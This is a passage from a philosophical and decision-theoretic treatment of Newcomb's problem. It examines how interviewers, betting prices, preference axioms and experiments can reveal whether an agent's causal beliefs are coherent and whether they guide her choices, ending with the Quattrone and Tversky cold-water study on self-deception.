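Many people will be unsure whether the choice influences the prediction. Let c be the agent's probability that the choice produces the prediction, and 1 − c her probability that it has no influence. Her answers for a forced one-boxing and a forced two-boxing should then be 0.68 + 0.27c and 0.68 − 0.63c. If c is 4/9, for instance, they are 0.80 and 0.40. The average of the two answers, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, is still 0.68 for any value of c.

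### What a mismatch could indicate

The table takes the agent's first three numbers as given and lists some further answers she might give.

| Further answer | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Box full before choosing: 0.5 | Incoherence, or she now thinks one-boxing only 0.5 likely |
| Forced one / forced two: 0.68 / 0.68 | She denies influence |
| Forced one / forced two: 0.80 / 0.40 | She is unsure, with c = 4/9 |
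| Forced one / forced two: 0.95 / 0.05 | She believes in influence, or took the question as conditional |
| Forced one / forced two: 0.50 / 0.50 | Incoherence, or she answered about the coin that triggers the device |

On any causal view, the pair 0.50 and 0.50 is a bad answer here, though it was a good one for Ann and Cara when they thought their two acts equally likely. The agent gives probability 0.665 to the possibility that she would take one box anyway and that it is full. Forcing her to do what she would have done anyway shouldn't change the contents, so her probability that the opaque box is full after she is forced to take one box can't be below 0.665. By the same reasoning, her probability that it is full after she is forced to take both can't exceed 0.715, because she gives 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 to taking both anyway and finding the opaque box empty.

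A pair such as 0.80 and 0.60 stays within those limits, but its weighted average is 0.74, so no value of c produces the pair. She may hold a more complicated view, in which the predictor reads her disposition and her act also has some effect, or she may have picked round numbers. The interviewer would have to ask about the arrows to find out.

A consistency check cannot distinguish between two explanations for answers of 0.95 and 0.05. A respondent who believes the act has a causal influence and one who overlooked the device would both give these numbers, which are coherent in either case. The question is worth asking again about a stranger whose hand the device moves, since people more easily miss that an act is forced when it is their own.

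Differences in wording can also make answers that express the same belief appear inconsistent. *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation* (Shou and Smithson, 2015) compared questions about causal structure, causal strength and predicted outcomes. The type of question substantially affected both the average response and how much participants agreed with one another. If a respondent draws no arrow from choice to prediction but gives interventional answers of 0.75 and 0.55, the change of format may explain some of the gap.

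Matching answers can also misrepresent an agent's beliefs. In an experiment by Musolff and Zimmermann (2025), described by Ambuehl and colleagues, participants did not know which of two models determined the outcomes. When they had to calculate each model's outcomes themselves, they used only the more likely model, though they still acknowledged that the other might be right. An agent who is 90 per cent sure that her act has no influence may likewise ignore the possibility that it does, and answer 0.68 twice when her beliefs imply about 0.71 and 0.62. With the standard payoffs, the 10 per cent doubt she ignored is enough to make a causal agent one-box.

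Timing matters because people change their minds while they deliberate. If the agent's probability of taking one box rises from 0.7 to 0.9, her probability of a full box should rise from 0.68 to 0.86. An interviewer who recorded the baseline early and the interventional answers late would compare 0.68 with 0.86 and wrongly suspect incoherence, or foresight by the predictor. The interviewer can avoid this by asking for the act probability again with each answer.

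The agent's answers about conditional probabilities can also change. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses an argument by Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey that starts from a "tickle", a signal the agent can feel that indicates what the predictor did. Once she has felt it, her act gives her no further evidence of what the predictor did. Eells and Jeffrey thought that her own beliefs and desires could serve the same purpose, because whatever the predictor detected must affect her choice through them. As she comes to know them, P(full | one box) and P(full | two boxes) should both approach P(full). Huttegger defends a version of this argument, with exceptions where the agent doubts that she will be fully effective in carrying out her choice.

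Late in her deliberation, the agent might therefore coherently give 0.90 and 0.85 where she earlier gave 0.95 and 0.05. From those two numbers alone, she looks like Dan, who thinks the predictor is guessing. Her forecasts about strangers would distinguish her from Dan, because she still expects the predictor to be right about them and he does not.

### From other players to oneself

Third-person forecasts, in which the forecaster's own choice plays no part, are useful because nobody has to predict an act while deciding on it, and the experimenter can check the answers against records. Problems arise when the experimenter applies these forecasts to the forecaster's own case.

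Suppose she gives 0.95 and 0.05 for other people but, thinking herself unusually hard to predict, gives 0.6 and 0.4 for herself. Her probability of a full box should then be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. An observer who assumed that her figures for other people also applied to her would expect 0.68 and wrongly conclude that her answers were inconsistent.

The mistake can also invalidate the observer's inference about her decision rule. In the version with prizes of $1,000 and $10,000, an evidential agent one-boxes only if her conditional probabilities differ by more than 0.1. If her own probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, then under the evidential rule she should take both boxes. But an observer who relied on her forecasts about strangers would assume a gap of 0.9 and, seeing her take both boxes, conclude that she must be following the causal rule.

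She might have a principled reason for thinking herself hard to predict. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and the situation. Her forecasts about strangers will reflect this claim if she applies it to everyone, but not if she thinks that only she is free and other people are creatures of habit.

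Being easy to predict causes a different problem. An agent who thinks the predictor is more accurate about her than about other people may have more extreme conditional probabilities, such as 0.99 and 0.01. The philosophy student in the game-show story was also easy to predict, but her conditional probabilities were both close to zero because she already knew the fact that made her predictable.

The observer can identify some of these cases by asking directly, "Is the predictor more or less likely to be right about you than about other people?" The observer could also ask about strangers who resemble the respondent more and more closely, ending with someone who reasons exactly as she does. That last forecast is no longer usefully third-person, because if she is sure that her double will choose as she does, a probability for the double's act is also a probability for her own. Some philosophers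 deny that she can have such a probability while she is making up her mind.

### Can a deliberating agent forecast her own act?

Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. The best-known argument for this view is Isaac Levi's, which he restates in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) as follows. An agent can choose a or b and prefers a. Someone offers her a bet that pays a fixed stake if she chooses a. She can buy the bet and then choose a, so she should accept any price up to the full stake. Her betting rate for a is therefore 1. If her probability equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will choose a.

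But Levi holds that someone who is deliberating must treat each of her options as a serious possibility. If she is certain that she will choose a, then b is not an option for her. If she were certain in this way about every choice she faced, principles of rational choice would never rule out anything open to her. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should assign probabilities to her options while deliberating.

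Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines Spohn's and Levi's arguments and finds that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. One of his objections, which Levi quotes, is that being prepared to buy the bet and choose *a* as a package does not imply being prepared to buy the bet on its own. An agent who has any doubt that she will go through with *a* has reason not to pay nearly the full stake. Levi answers that in his example she controls both parts of the package and has no such doubt. If she does doubt that *a* will follow, Levi thinks she is only deciding whether to bet, not choosing between *a* and *b*.

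Levi's reply protects the argument, but he acknowledges that the argument depends on equating probability with betting rate. He allows that a deliberating agent could coherently have probabilities for her acts that are not betting rates, but he thinks they would be useless to her. That is a poor reason for an interviewer not to ask for them, since the interviewer needs the 0.7 only to check her other answers.

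In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the Spohn–Levi view outright. He argues that a deliberating agent is uncertain what she will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. If her probabilities vanished when she began to deliberate and came back when she finished, neither change would be a response to evidence. Hájek imagines an agent deciding between two job offers when one university raises its salary by $10,000, and thinks it natural for her probability of accepting that offer to rise before she has decided. He also imagines someone who forecasts an agent's choice from a full description and then discovers that he is that agent, and thinks it would be odd for the forecast to disappear at that moment.

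His most relevant objection for Newcomb's problem is that a ban on act probabilities also rules out precise probabilities for other propositions. Suppose the agent gives the box a 0.95 probability of being full if she takes one box, 0.05 if she takes both, and 0.68 overall. These answers imply that P(one box) = (0.68 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.7, even if nobody has asked her about her choice. If she is not allowed a probability for her act, she is not allowed a precise one for the box being full either, only a range from 0.05 to 0.95.

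Whether P(full | my act) has a value under Levi's ban depends on how one defines conditional probability. On the usual ratio definition, it is undefined if the agent has no probability for one-boxing. But Levi's ban covers unconditional probabilities for options, and Hájek has long argued that conditional probabilities can exist where the ratio does not. For example, the probability of a proposition given itself should be 1, even if the proposition has no unconditional probability. Someone who treats conditional probability as basic can therefore agree with Levi and still answer 0.95 and 0.05.

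On Hájek's view, the interviewer can ask for all the numbers at any time and run the whole check. On Levi's view, the agent doesn't have the 0.68 while she is deliberating, so her two interventional answers can't be required to equal it. A weaker check is still possible, because an agent who denies influence must give the same answer for both forced acts, whatever she thinks about the box. Giving the same answer is also all she needs to follow the causal rule on the standard payoffs. Levi allows her to forecast her act when she isn't deliberating, so an interviewer could ask for the 0.7 beforehand, though it may have changed by the time she chooses.

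The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that much of it is about words. The ban holds if one defines credence by betting behaviour, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did, but a trivial extension of his model removes the ban. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the original idea as a claim that an agent should ignore predictions of her own behaviour when deliberating. On that reading, she can hold and report the credence of 0.7, as long as she sets it aside when she decides.

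Whoever is right, the question "How likely are you to take one box?" can elicit either a prediction or a decision. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) holds that both leave a person with a view of her future, based on evidence of what is likely if it is a prediction and on her reasons for acting if it is a decision. A respondent who replies "100 per cent" may be announcing a decision. An interviewer who put 1 into the sum would then expect her to give a probability of 0.95 that the box is full. If she says 0.68 instead, she may have been forecasting in one answer and declaring an intention in the other.

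### Ambuehl and Huang's experiment

Researchers can test whether people's causal beliefs are consistent without using a predictor. In an unpublished 2025 study, which Ambuehl and colleagues describe, Sandro Ambuehl and Jindi Huang had participants interact with a system of three binary variables for 100 rounds. They then asked participants for the probabilities of each variable and their full set of interventional beliefs. Participants also drew a graph of the causal relations.

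Theorists had already shown how to recover an agent's causal graph from choices alone, but some of their methods require an impractically large number of choices, and another assumes that people make no mistakes in fitting a model to data. All of these methods also assume that the agent maximises expected utility in a known way, which an observer of Newcomb choices cannot take for granted. Ambuehl and Huang's coherence test applies to stated beliefs and does not need this assumption.

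Fitting each possible graph to the data gives a list of the interventional probabilities that someone who accepted that graph would hold. A participant's answers are strictly coherent if they match the list for a single graph, and loosely coherent if they match a weighted average of several lists, as they might if the participant is unsure which graph is right.

Three variables allow 25 graphs, but the lists of answers these graphs imply overlap a great deal, so mixtures of them fit fewer sets of answers than the number of graphs might suggest. The Newcomb example shows why on a smaller scale, if we treat the box as full exactly when the predictor expects one-boxing and consider only the choice and the prediction. An arrow from choice to prediction yields interventional answers of 0.95 and 0.05. An arrow from prediction to choice yields 0.68 for both, as does having no arrow. Every mixture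 of the three graphs therefore lies on the straight line between (0.95, 0.05) and (0.68, 0.68), whereas a respondent could give any pair of answers in the unit square.

Participants' answers were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture than random answers were, with or without a correction for people's tendency to distort probabilities. The answers therefore had considerable causal structure, but random answers are a weak benchmark, and a substantial part of the variation remained unexplained. One likely reason is that people judge causal links one at a time. Ambuehl and colleagues cite experiments in which participants who had observed a chain from X to Y to Z often added a direct link from X to Z that did not exist.

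In this experiment, numerical answers predicted choices well, but drawings predicted neither the choices nor the numerical answers. A conflict between a respondent's drawing and her numbers is therefore little reason to distrust the numbers.

In *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, Ambuehl and Huang (2026) registered a newer version of the experiment, which is under way with a planned 1,080 participants and an end date of 1 September 2026. No results seem to have appeared yet. Each condition has 80 rounds, and the analysis plan sets stricter standards of comparison. Ambuehl and Huang will repeat some questions to measure how much of the misfit is noise. They will also estimate the mixture on some participants and test it on others, so that a flexible model can't succeed just by fitting chance patterns in the data. They note in the plan that different mixtures can imply the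 same answers. A good fit would therefore show that the beliefs are coherent, but not which graphs a participant has in mind.

One of the planned tasks comes close to Newcomb's problem. An outcome affects a signal, and the participant sees the signal, chooses an act, and then sees the outcome. The act has no effect on the outcome, although the order of events may suggest that it does. If participants come to believe that it does, their interventional answers should show this. But because they see the signal before they act, the signal plays the same role as the tickle in Eells and Jeffrey's argument. Given the signal, the act provides no further evidence about the outcome, so an evidential agent and a causal agent who both understood the set-up would choose alike. The task can therefore test how well people's answers capture their causal beliefs, but not whether those answers would still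 predict choices where the evidential and causal rules disagree.

A respondent whose answers are perfectly coherent may still be insincere. Bob could pass for Cara by working out 0.68 and giving it twice, and a coherence check would not detect the pretence. A respondent may also answer sincerely but not use those answers when she chooses. She may treat the questions as an exercise in probability, get every number right from the description of the puzzle, and then choose a box for unrelated reasons. To rule out this second possibility, an experimenter has to change what she believes and see whether her choice changes with it.

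## Bets and preferences outside the Newcomb choice

An agent can give coherent answers without risking any money, so an observer may prefer to learn from how she spends it, provided the decision is not the Newcomb choice itself. If she would pay for one intervention rather than another, or buys a bet on the contents of the box, she reveals some of her causal beliefs. Some theorems show how to recover a causal graph from choices alone, but they were not developed with predictors in mind, and each faces a different problem when the agent follows the evidential rule.

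### Ranking interventions

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, start from an agent who ranks interventions. They use structural causal models, like those in the discussion of backtracking, with exogenous variables and an equation for each of the others. An intervention sets one or more of the variables that have equations. The agent also ranks conditional plans of the form "if φ, do A; otherwise do B", where φ is any statement about the variables. The observer sees only this ranking. If it satisfies five axioms, there is a causal model, a probability distribution over the exogenous variables and a utility function over outcomes such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected utility:

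EU(A) = Σ p(u) × utility(outcome of A when the exogenous variables take the values u)

The observer recovers the equations by testing whether the agent is indifferent between setting only Y to y and setting both Y to y and Z to z. If the agent is indifferent, she must think that Z would equal z anyway if Y were set to y.

Suppose Bob and Cara were both disposed to take two boxes, the predictor foresaw this, and their opaque boxes are empty. Bob thinks one-boxing would have filled his opaque box, so he is indifferent between an intervention that makes him take one box and an intervention that also fills it. Cara thinks hers would be empty regardless, so she would pay a great deal for the extra filling and is indifferent between taking one box and taking one box with the opaque box emptied. Her indifference shows only what she expects after one-boxing. To learn whether she denies influence,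 the observer has to repeat the test with the act set to two-boxing and see whether the expected contents change. Cara still expects an empty box, whereas Bob's expectation changes from full to empty.

The test works only for things the agent cares about. An agent who wants only money is indifferent to what is written in the predictor's notebook once the box has been filled or left empty, so her preferences can't show whether she thinks her choice changes the notebook. For the model to be unique, Halpern and Piermont therefore require that exactly one value of each remaining variable pass the indifference test after any intervention. The contents of the box easily meet this condition because a million dollars is at stake.

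Doubt is harder to accommodate, because the axioms don't allow the agent to be uncertain about the equations themselves. An agent who thinks there is a one in ten chance that her act influences the prediction would not be indifferent to either an extra filling or an extra emptying. The observer could add an exogenous variable for whether the influence exists, and the agent's probability for that variable would measure her doubt.

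### What an evidential agent does to the axioms

The cancellation axiom secures the probabilities and utilities. It applies to two equally long lists of plans that, in every possible state of the world, prescribe the same interventions, each the same number of times. If the agent likes each plan before the last on the first list at least as much as its counterpart on the second, then she must like the last plan on the second list at least as much as the last plan on the first. Otherwise she would rank one list above the other even though they prescribe the same interventions in every state.

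Ann breaks this axiom in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an assistant who can see inside the opaque box will carry out her plan, so that she can make her act depend on the contents. She expects a full box with probability 0.95 if she plans simply to take one box and 0.05 if she plans simply to take both. Her expected payoffs for the two mixed plans depend on how the predictor treats people who make them:

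| Plan | If mixed planners count as one-boxers | If mixed planners count as two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| Take both boxes | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $950,950 | $50,050 |
| One if full, both if empty | $950,050 | $50,950 |

The two mixed plans together prescribe the same acts as the two simple plans. Whether the box is full or empty, each pair has one plan that takes one box and one that takes both. If mixed planners count as one-boxers, Ann prefers "both if full, one if empty" to taking one box. Cancellation then requires her to like taking both boxes at least as much as "one if full, both if empty", but she values taking both about $900,000 less. If mixed planners count as two-boxers, she prefers taking one box to "both if full, one if empty". Cancellation then requires her to like "one if full, both if empty" at least as much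 as taking both boxes, but she values that mixed plan $50 less.

Cara passes, because her probability of a full box stays at 0.68 whichever plan she considers. Her four payoffs, in the order of the table, are $680,000, $681,000, $680,680 and $680,320.

An evidential agent can also satisfy cancellation for these four plans. If the predictor fills the box for half of the mixed planners, Ann does so because she values both mixed plans at $500,500. But she then prefers taking one box to a plan that differs only by adding $1,000 when the box is full. An observer who trusted the theorem would wrongly conclude that she either dislikes the $1,000 or thinks taking both boxes empties the opaque one.

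All this assumes that Ann chooses the plan. If a coin the predictor did not foresee determines what the assistant does instead, the observer can ask Ann which result she would rather hear about. The results give her no evidence about the contents, so she ranks them as Cara does, and the correct graph for her follows from the theorem. But it is hard to get her to rank them seriously, because once her ranking determines what happens, it may again be evidence of the disposition that the predictor read.

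### Interventions with bets, and choices of a single act

In *Causality*, Schenone (2017) has the agent choose both an intervention and a bet on the variables that the intervention leaves alone. The bets reveal a probability distribution for each intervention. One variable causes another if changing the first changes how the agent bets on the second when all the remaining variables are held fixed by intervention. Schenone proves that, given some background assumptions, three axioms hold exactly when a single causal graph represents both the agent's causal judgements and the dependencies in her beliefs.

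In Schenone's example, an analyst named Alex bets on Mr Kane's earnings. Alex may bet differently after seeing that Mr Kane got a degree than after forcing him to get one. Alex is intervening on someone else's conduct. If Ann instead intervenes on her own act, she treats her intervention as evidence, and what the theorem implies about her causal beliefs depends on which variables the observer has listed.

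When the act and the contents are the only variables listed, Ann bets at 0.95 on a full box after setting her act to one-boxing and at 0.05 after setting it to two-boxing, so the definition gives her an arrow from act to contents. If filling or emptying the box herself would give her no evidence about her act, she satisfies all three axioms and gets the same graph as Bob. Cara, who holds the ordinary causal view, violates Schenone's third axiom. She thinks neither variable causes the other but expects them to be correlated, which the axiom allows only if a listed cause explains the correlation.

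Adding the disposition to the list resolves Cara's case, because the disposition causes both the act and the contents. For Ann, there is now an arrow from her disposition to her act, since changing the disposition would change what she does. There is also an arrow from her act back to her disposition, since setting her act changes her bets about what sort of person she is. The two arrows form a loop, which Schenone's first axiom rules out. Schenone requires the list to include any possible common cause, so an observer who follows his instructions would notice that something is wrong, but would still have to work out whether the agent was confused about causes or was following the evidential rule.

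The method in Ellis and Thysen's *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2022) requires much less of the agent. She sees data on what happened when people took various actions, then chooses an action herself. The observer changes the data and records how often she chooses each action. In their example, a doctor chooses between two treatments for Alzheimer's disease, using records of two features of the brain, plaques and tangles. If she thinks the treatment affects tangles, she predicts that 50 per cent of patients will be healthy under treatment *a* and 40 per cent under *b*. If she thinks tangles influenced which patients got which treatment, she predicts from the same records 40 per cent under *a* and 50 per cent under *b*, so she chooses *b*.

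The doctor's choices reveal which variables she regards as confounders, meaning causes that her action shares with something further along the path to the outcome. They also reveal the shortest causal routes she sees to the outcome from her action and from each confounder. Any other arrows in her graph do not affect her predictions, so her choices cannot reveal them.

An evidential agent fits this model with no apparent problem. Suppose the records cover 200 players, half disposed to take one box and half to take both, and 90 in each half acted on their disposition. Suppose also that the predictor read their dispositions almost perfectly. About 90 of the 100 people who took one box found it full, against about 10 of the 100 who took both. Ann compares these groups directly and expects about $900,000 from one box and $101,000 from two. Cara treats the disposition as a confounder, so she compares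 people with the same disposition, averages over the two dispositions, and gets about $500,000 and $501,000.

Ann's calculation matches Ellis and Thysen's formula for a graph with a single arrow from act to winnings and no confounder. The theorem therefore assigns her that graph, although she agrees with Cara that the disposition is a common cause. Bob, who thinks the choice causes the prediction, gets the same graph. To detect a confounder, Ellis and Thysen use data in which the suspected confounder is the only variable that varies with the act. An agent who still prefers one act must be adjusting for the confounder. Cara may prefer one, while Ann and Bob will be indifferent, so the test groups Ann with Bob, just as the Newcomb choice did.

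Ambuehl and colleagues describe a later version of this work in which a single dataset is enough to recover everything in the graph that affects the agent's predictions, provided that the observer knows the agent's utilities and the agent's choices follow a particular random pattern. This doesn't help with Ann, because these theorems all assume the causal rule, that the agent maximises expected utility over her causal model or over the predictions she draws from it. In Sjölander's notation, they recover M on the assumption that D = CDT. An observer who is unsure about D needs decisions in which both rules recommend the same thing to anyone with the same beliefs.

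### The price of a bet on the box

Some bets meet this requirement, and their timing matters more than their subject. The agent from the previous section has a probability of a full box of 0.95 if she takes one box, 0.05 if she takes both and 0.68 overall. The experimenter sells a ticket that pays $1 if the box is full. The table shows the most that agents with these probabilities would pay for the ticket, depending on when they can buy it.

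| Ticket on a full box | Cara (causal, denies influence) | Ann (evidential, denies influence) | Bob (causal, believes in influence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing, with no strings attached | $0.68 | $0.68 | $0.68 |
| Before choosing, only together with one-boxing | $0.68 | $0.95 | $0.95 |
| After taking one box | $0.95 | $0.95 | $0.95 |
| After a device forces one-boxing | $0.68 | $0.68 | $0.95 |

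The second row is a small-scale version of the Newcomb choice. For Cara, one-boxing with the ticket beats one-boxing without it by 0.68 minus the price, because her act doesn't change the box's contents. Ann supposes that she chooses the package when she evaluates it, and given that choice the box is full with probability 0.95. If two agents are known to deny that their choice influences the contents, we can therefore tell their decision rules apart by the price each will pay for the ticket, but this price doesn't distinguish Ann from Bob.

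Once the agent has taken one box, she should treat that act as evidence under both decision rules, so her betting price measures her conditional belief. If a device has forced the act, her price measures her interventional belief, and it distinguishes Bob from the other two without any assumption about decision rules. (If Bob thinks that his decision, rather than his hand, influences the box, the device has to act on his decision.) Philosophers who hold that a causal belief is nothing more than such dispositions would say that these prices are the belief, while others would call them good evidence of it.

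Cara's price for the package is hard to observe because she normally prefers to take both boxes and so never buys the ticket. The experimenter can address this by leaving the transparent box empty. Cara then thinks neither act pays more than the other, so she will take one box if the ticket costs less than her probability of a full box. But her price rises with q, her probability of one-boxing. She will pay 0.05 + 0.9q dollars, which is 14 cents when she is nearly sure she will take both boxes and 95 cents when she has decided to take one. Ann also pays 95 cents, so the experimenter has to measure Cara's price while she is still undecided.

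Wealth can distort the prices even more. A dollar is worth less to someone who has just received a million, and the ticket pays only when the box is full. Suppose the agent owns $50,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. After one-boxing, a dollar is worth 21 times as much to her if the box is empty as it is if the box is full. If she thinks the box is full with probability 0.95, she will pay only about 48 cents for the ticket, and if she thinks the probability is 0.68, she will pay about 9 cents. An experimenter who read 48 cents as a probability would think she had little faith in the predictor. Playing the game for $10 and $1 removes most of the distortion.

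The most important condition is that the predictor does not respond to the bet. If the box is more likely to be empty when the predictor expects someone to bet on it, the price will also reflect that. Buying the ticket must also give the agent no new evidence about herself. If eager buyers tend to be one-boxers, an evidential agent whose hand the device has moved may treat her purchase as evidence that the box is full and pay more than 68 cents.

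### Bets that somebody has predicted

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a case in which this condition fails. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box he predicted she would not buy, and his predictions are right with probability 0.75. As the buyer, Ann thinks any box she buys has a 0.25 chance of containing $3, so she expects 75 cents from it and keeps her dollar.

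Cara reasons that the contents are already settled. She can buy at most one box, so the seller must have put money in at least one of them, and her probabilities that each box contains money add up to at least 1. One of these probabilities must therefore be at least 0.5, so she values that box at $1.50 or more. She buys it and loses 25 cents on average. Switching to the other box won't help, because whichever way she leans, one box always looks worth at least $1.50 to her.

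Cara and Ann both think the seller is right three times in four, but an observer who inferred their beliefs from whether they buy the box would credit them with different beliefs about him. The observer would reason that anyone who pays $1 for a chance of $3 must think the chance is at least one in three, and that anyone who refuses must think it lower. Cara also values the box less once she has bought it, because her purchase is evidence that it is empty. She will then sell it for anything over 75 cents, and if somebody offers her 80 cents, she loses 20 cents for certain. Oesterheld and Conitzer also extend their example to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of deals over time that together lose the agent money whatever happens.

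A bet about its own causes has the same effect without a predictor. In "Betting on the Past", an example Ahmed discusses in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the agent must take one of two bets on the proposition P that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. But if she believes that she is free to choose and that earlier causes determine her choice, she is sure that she will lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and win $1 if she takes Bet 2. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed argues that the causal rule is wrong because it recommends Bet 1 when she should take Bet 2.

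Neither choice of bet reveals the agent's probability for P. Bet 1 is better at every fixed probability, so taking it is compatible with all of them, and no fixed probability explains taking Bet 2. An agent who takes Bet 2 may be following the evidential rule, or following the causal rule while believing that she can influence the past. The blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* adds another possibility, based on Cian Dorr's argument that in a deterministic world the past depends counterfactually on the present. If the causal rule uses counterfactuals of that kind, it gives the recommendations Ahmed favours without backward causation, which makes the choice of bet as ambiguous as the choice of boxes.

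Bets on the laws of nature have a related problem. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga considers "suppositional" theories, which evaluate each act by supposing that the agent performs it. He proves that no such theory can both give the sensible answer when an agent bets on deterministic laws she is confident of and recommend two-boxing in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. So a committed two-boxer might bet against laws she firmly believes in, and an observer who took her bet at face value would misjudge even her beliefs about physics.

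### Paying for accurate forecasts

Experimenters often pay for forecasts instead of selling tickets. They use a proper scoring rule, a payment scheme under which stating one's true probability maximises expected payment, provided the report does not bear on the outcome. A common version pays 1 − (x − r)² dollars, where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty. For an agent whose probability is p, the expected payment is:

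1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²

If p stays fixed as r varies, the best report is r = p. With p = 0.68, reporting 0.68 earns about 78 cents on average, while reporting 0.95 earns about 71 cents.

The guarantee fails if p changes with r. Suppose the predictor foresaw the report as well as the choice, and is more likely to fill the box for people who report more confidence that it is full, so that P(full | report r) = 0.2 + 0.6r. The only honest report, meaning one that matches the probability it implies, is then 0.5. Substituting 0.2 + 0.6r for p gives an expected payment of 0.8 − 0.2r + 0.2r² dollars, which is lowest at the honest report, at 75 cents, and highest at 0 and 1, at 80 cents.

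Ann will therefore report 0 or 1. Cara, who thinks the contents are already fixed, will report her current probability of 0.68. This report gives her new evidence about what the predictor foresaw, and her probability falls to about 0.61. The two agents have the same beliefs but give very different reports, and neither report matches what the agent believes afterwards. If somebody fills the box based on the report, the report causally affects the outcome, and Cara will exaggerate too.

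Scoring an agent's forecast of her own act has a similar weakness, since she can forecast with certainty that she will take one box and then do it. The payment for the forecast is usually too small to change a choice worth thousands of dollars, but it can change the choice of an agent who is close to indifferent. The experimenter can more safely score forecasts about strangers' boxes, or about the agent's own box after an unforeseen device has forced her act. The experimenter should ask the question without warning after the predictor has finished, and nobody should see the answer until the box is open.

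## Tests of whether stated beliefs guide action

A payment can give an agent a reason to report its beliefs honestly, but the agent may base its choices on something else. An experimenter has to compare what the agent says with what it does to find out whether its stated beliefs guide its choices. Psychologists made this comparison in people decades before anyone tried it on language models, and their best-known experiment has almost the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

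### Cold water and good news

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes the cover story. After the first trial, the experimenters told the students that an inborn heart condition that shortens life changes how exercise affects tolerance of cold. Some heard that a bad heart raises tolerance and others that it lowers it, and they saw charts of lifespans for the two types of heart. They then rode an exercise bicycle for a minute and put their arms back in the water. Most changed their tolerance in the direction that supposedly indicated a good heart.

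The heart corresponds to the disposition in Newcomb's problem because it affects both tolerance and lifespan but can't be improved by keeping an arm in cold water. So the students seem to have followed the evidential rule, choosing an act that was good news about their hearts but could not change them. However, most of them denied having tried to change their tolerance, and someone who knowingly followed the evidential rule would have had no reason to try.

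Suppose that half of all people have a good heart, and that tolerance naturally rises after exercise in 80 per cent of them and in 20 per cent of everyone else. A student whose tolerance rises, and who thinks she did nothing to raise it, should give probability 0.8 to having a good heart. If she knows that she gritted her teeth and would have done so with either heart, the rise is no evidence about her heart, and her probability should stay at 0.5. Eells and Jeffrey's argument relied on the same effect. In 1993 the Stanford University News Service reported that the few students who admitted trying to raise their tolerance had less confidence in the diagnosis. Tversky called denying the attempt "an essential step" in inferring good health.

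Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying to change their tolerance also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, replies that this second belief explains nothing. Wanting a healthy heart, and believing that a change in tolerance would be evidence of one, could make students hold out longer without their believing, at any level, that they were doing it on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that whatever changed the students' tolerance had to register both the natural level and the faked one, so the motive was producing evidence as well as biasing how the students interpreted it. This makes the case look unlike ordinary wishful thinking, but it doesn't establish a hidden belief, since people constantly adjust their balance to differences they have no beliefs about.

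Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a stroke patient who is a better example of someone acting on a belief he denies. He seemed unaware of anything on his left. When a target appeared there, he said there was none, but he answered much faster than when there was no target, and about as fast as when he detected targets on his right. Apparently he had noticed the target and stopped searching.

*Effort denial in self-deception* offers a compromise between Mele's view and that of Quattrone and Tversky. In its mixed belief model, people divide their belief between two causes of an act, their own free choice and something outside conscious control, and shift the weights in whatever way suits them. In the first experiment, women changed their tolerance of pain to get favourable evidence about the future quality of their skin, but judged their effort as though they had not. In the example with the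 hearts, a student who initially thought effort and nature equally likely to set her tolerance should give a good heart probability 0.6 after her tolerance rises, which is less reassuring than 0.8 but still favourable.

It is also unclear whether the students were following the evidential rule at all. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec model such choices with a formula that adds the value of good news to the ordinary value of an outcome:

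V(x) = u(x, θ*) + λ Σ v(θ) × p(θ | x)

Here x is how long the arm stays in the water, θ* is the person's actual sensitivity to cold, and u is the discomfort. The function v gives the relief or anxiety she would feel on discovering that her sensitivity was θ, and λ is the weight she puts on such feelings. Keeping the arm in the water causes relief, though it does not cause a healthy heart, so the second term can matter to a causal rule even though it looks evidential in using p(θ | x). A student who follows the causal rule and wants to feel reassured has a causal reason to keep her arm in the water, provided she can avoid noticing that she is trying. The experiment is therefore good evidence that students deceived themselves about their effort, but weak evidence that they followed an evidential rule, and it gives no reason to think that anyone believed cold water could improve the heart.

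The same formula is a problem for direct questions, because a statement is also an act, and a speaker may choose it partly for what she can infer about herself from it. In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's experiment, participants repeatedly judged how well they were doing in a competitive categorisation task. These judgements could not improve their performance, yet the degree of self-deception varied with the money at stake. Participants who deceived themselves moderately were the most confident.

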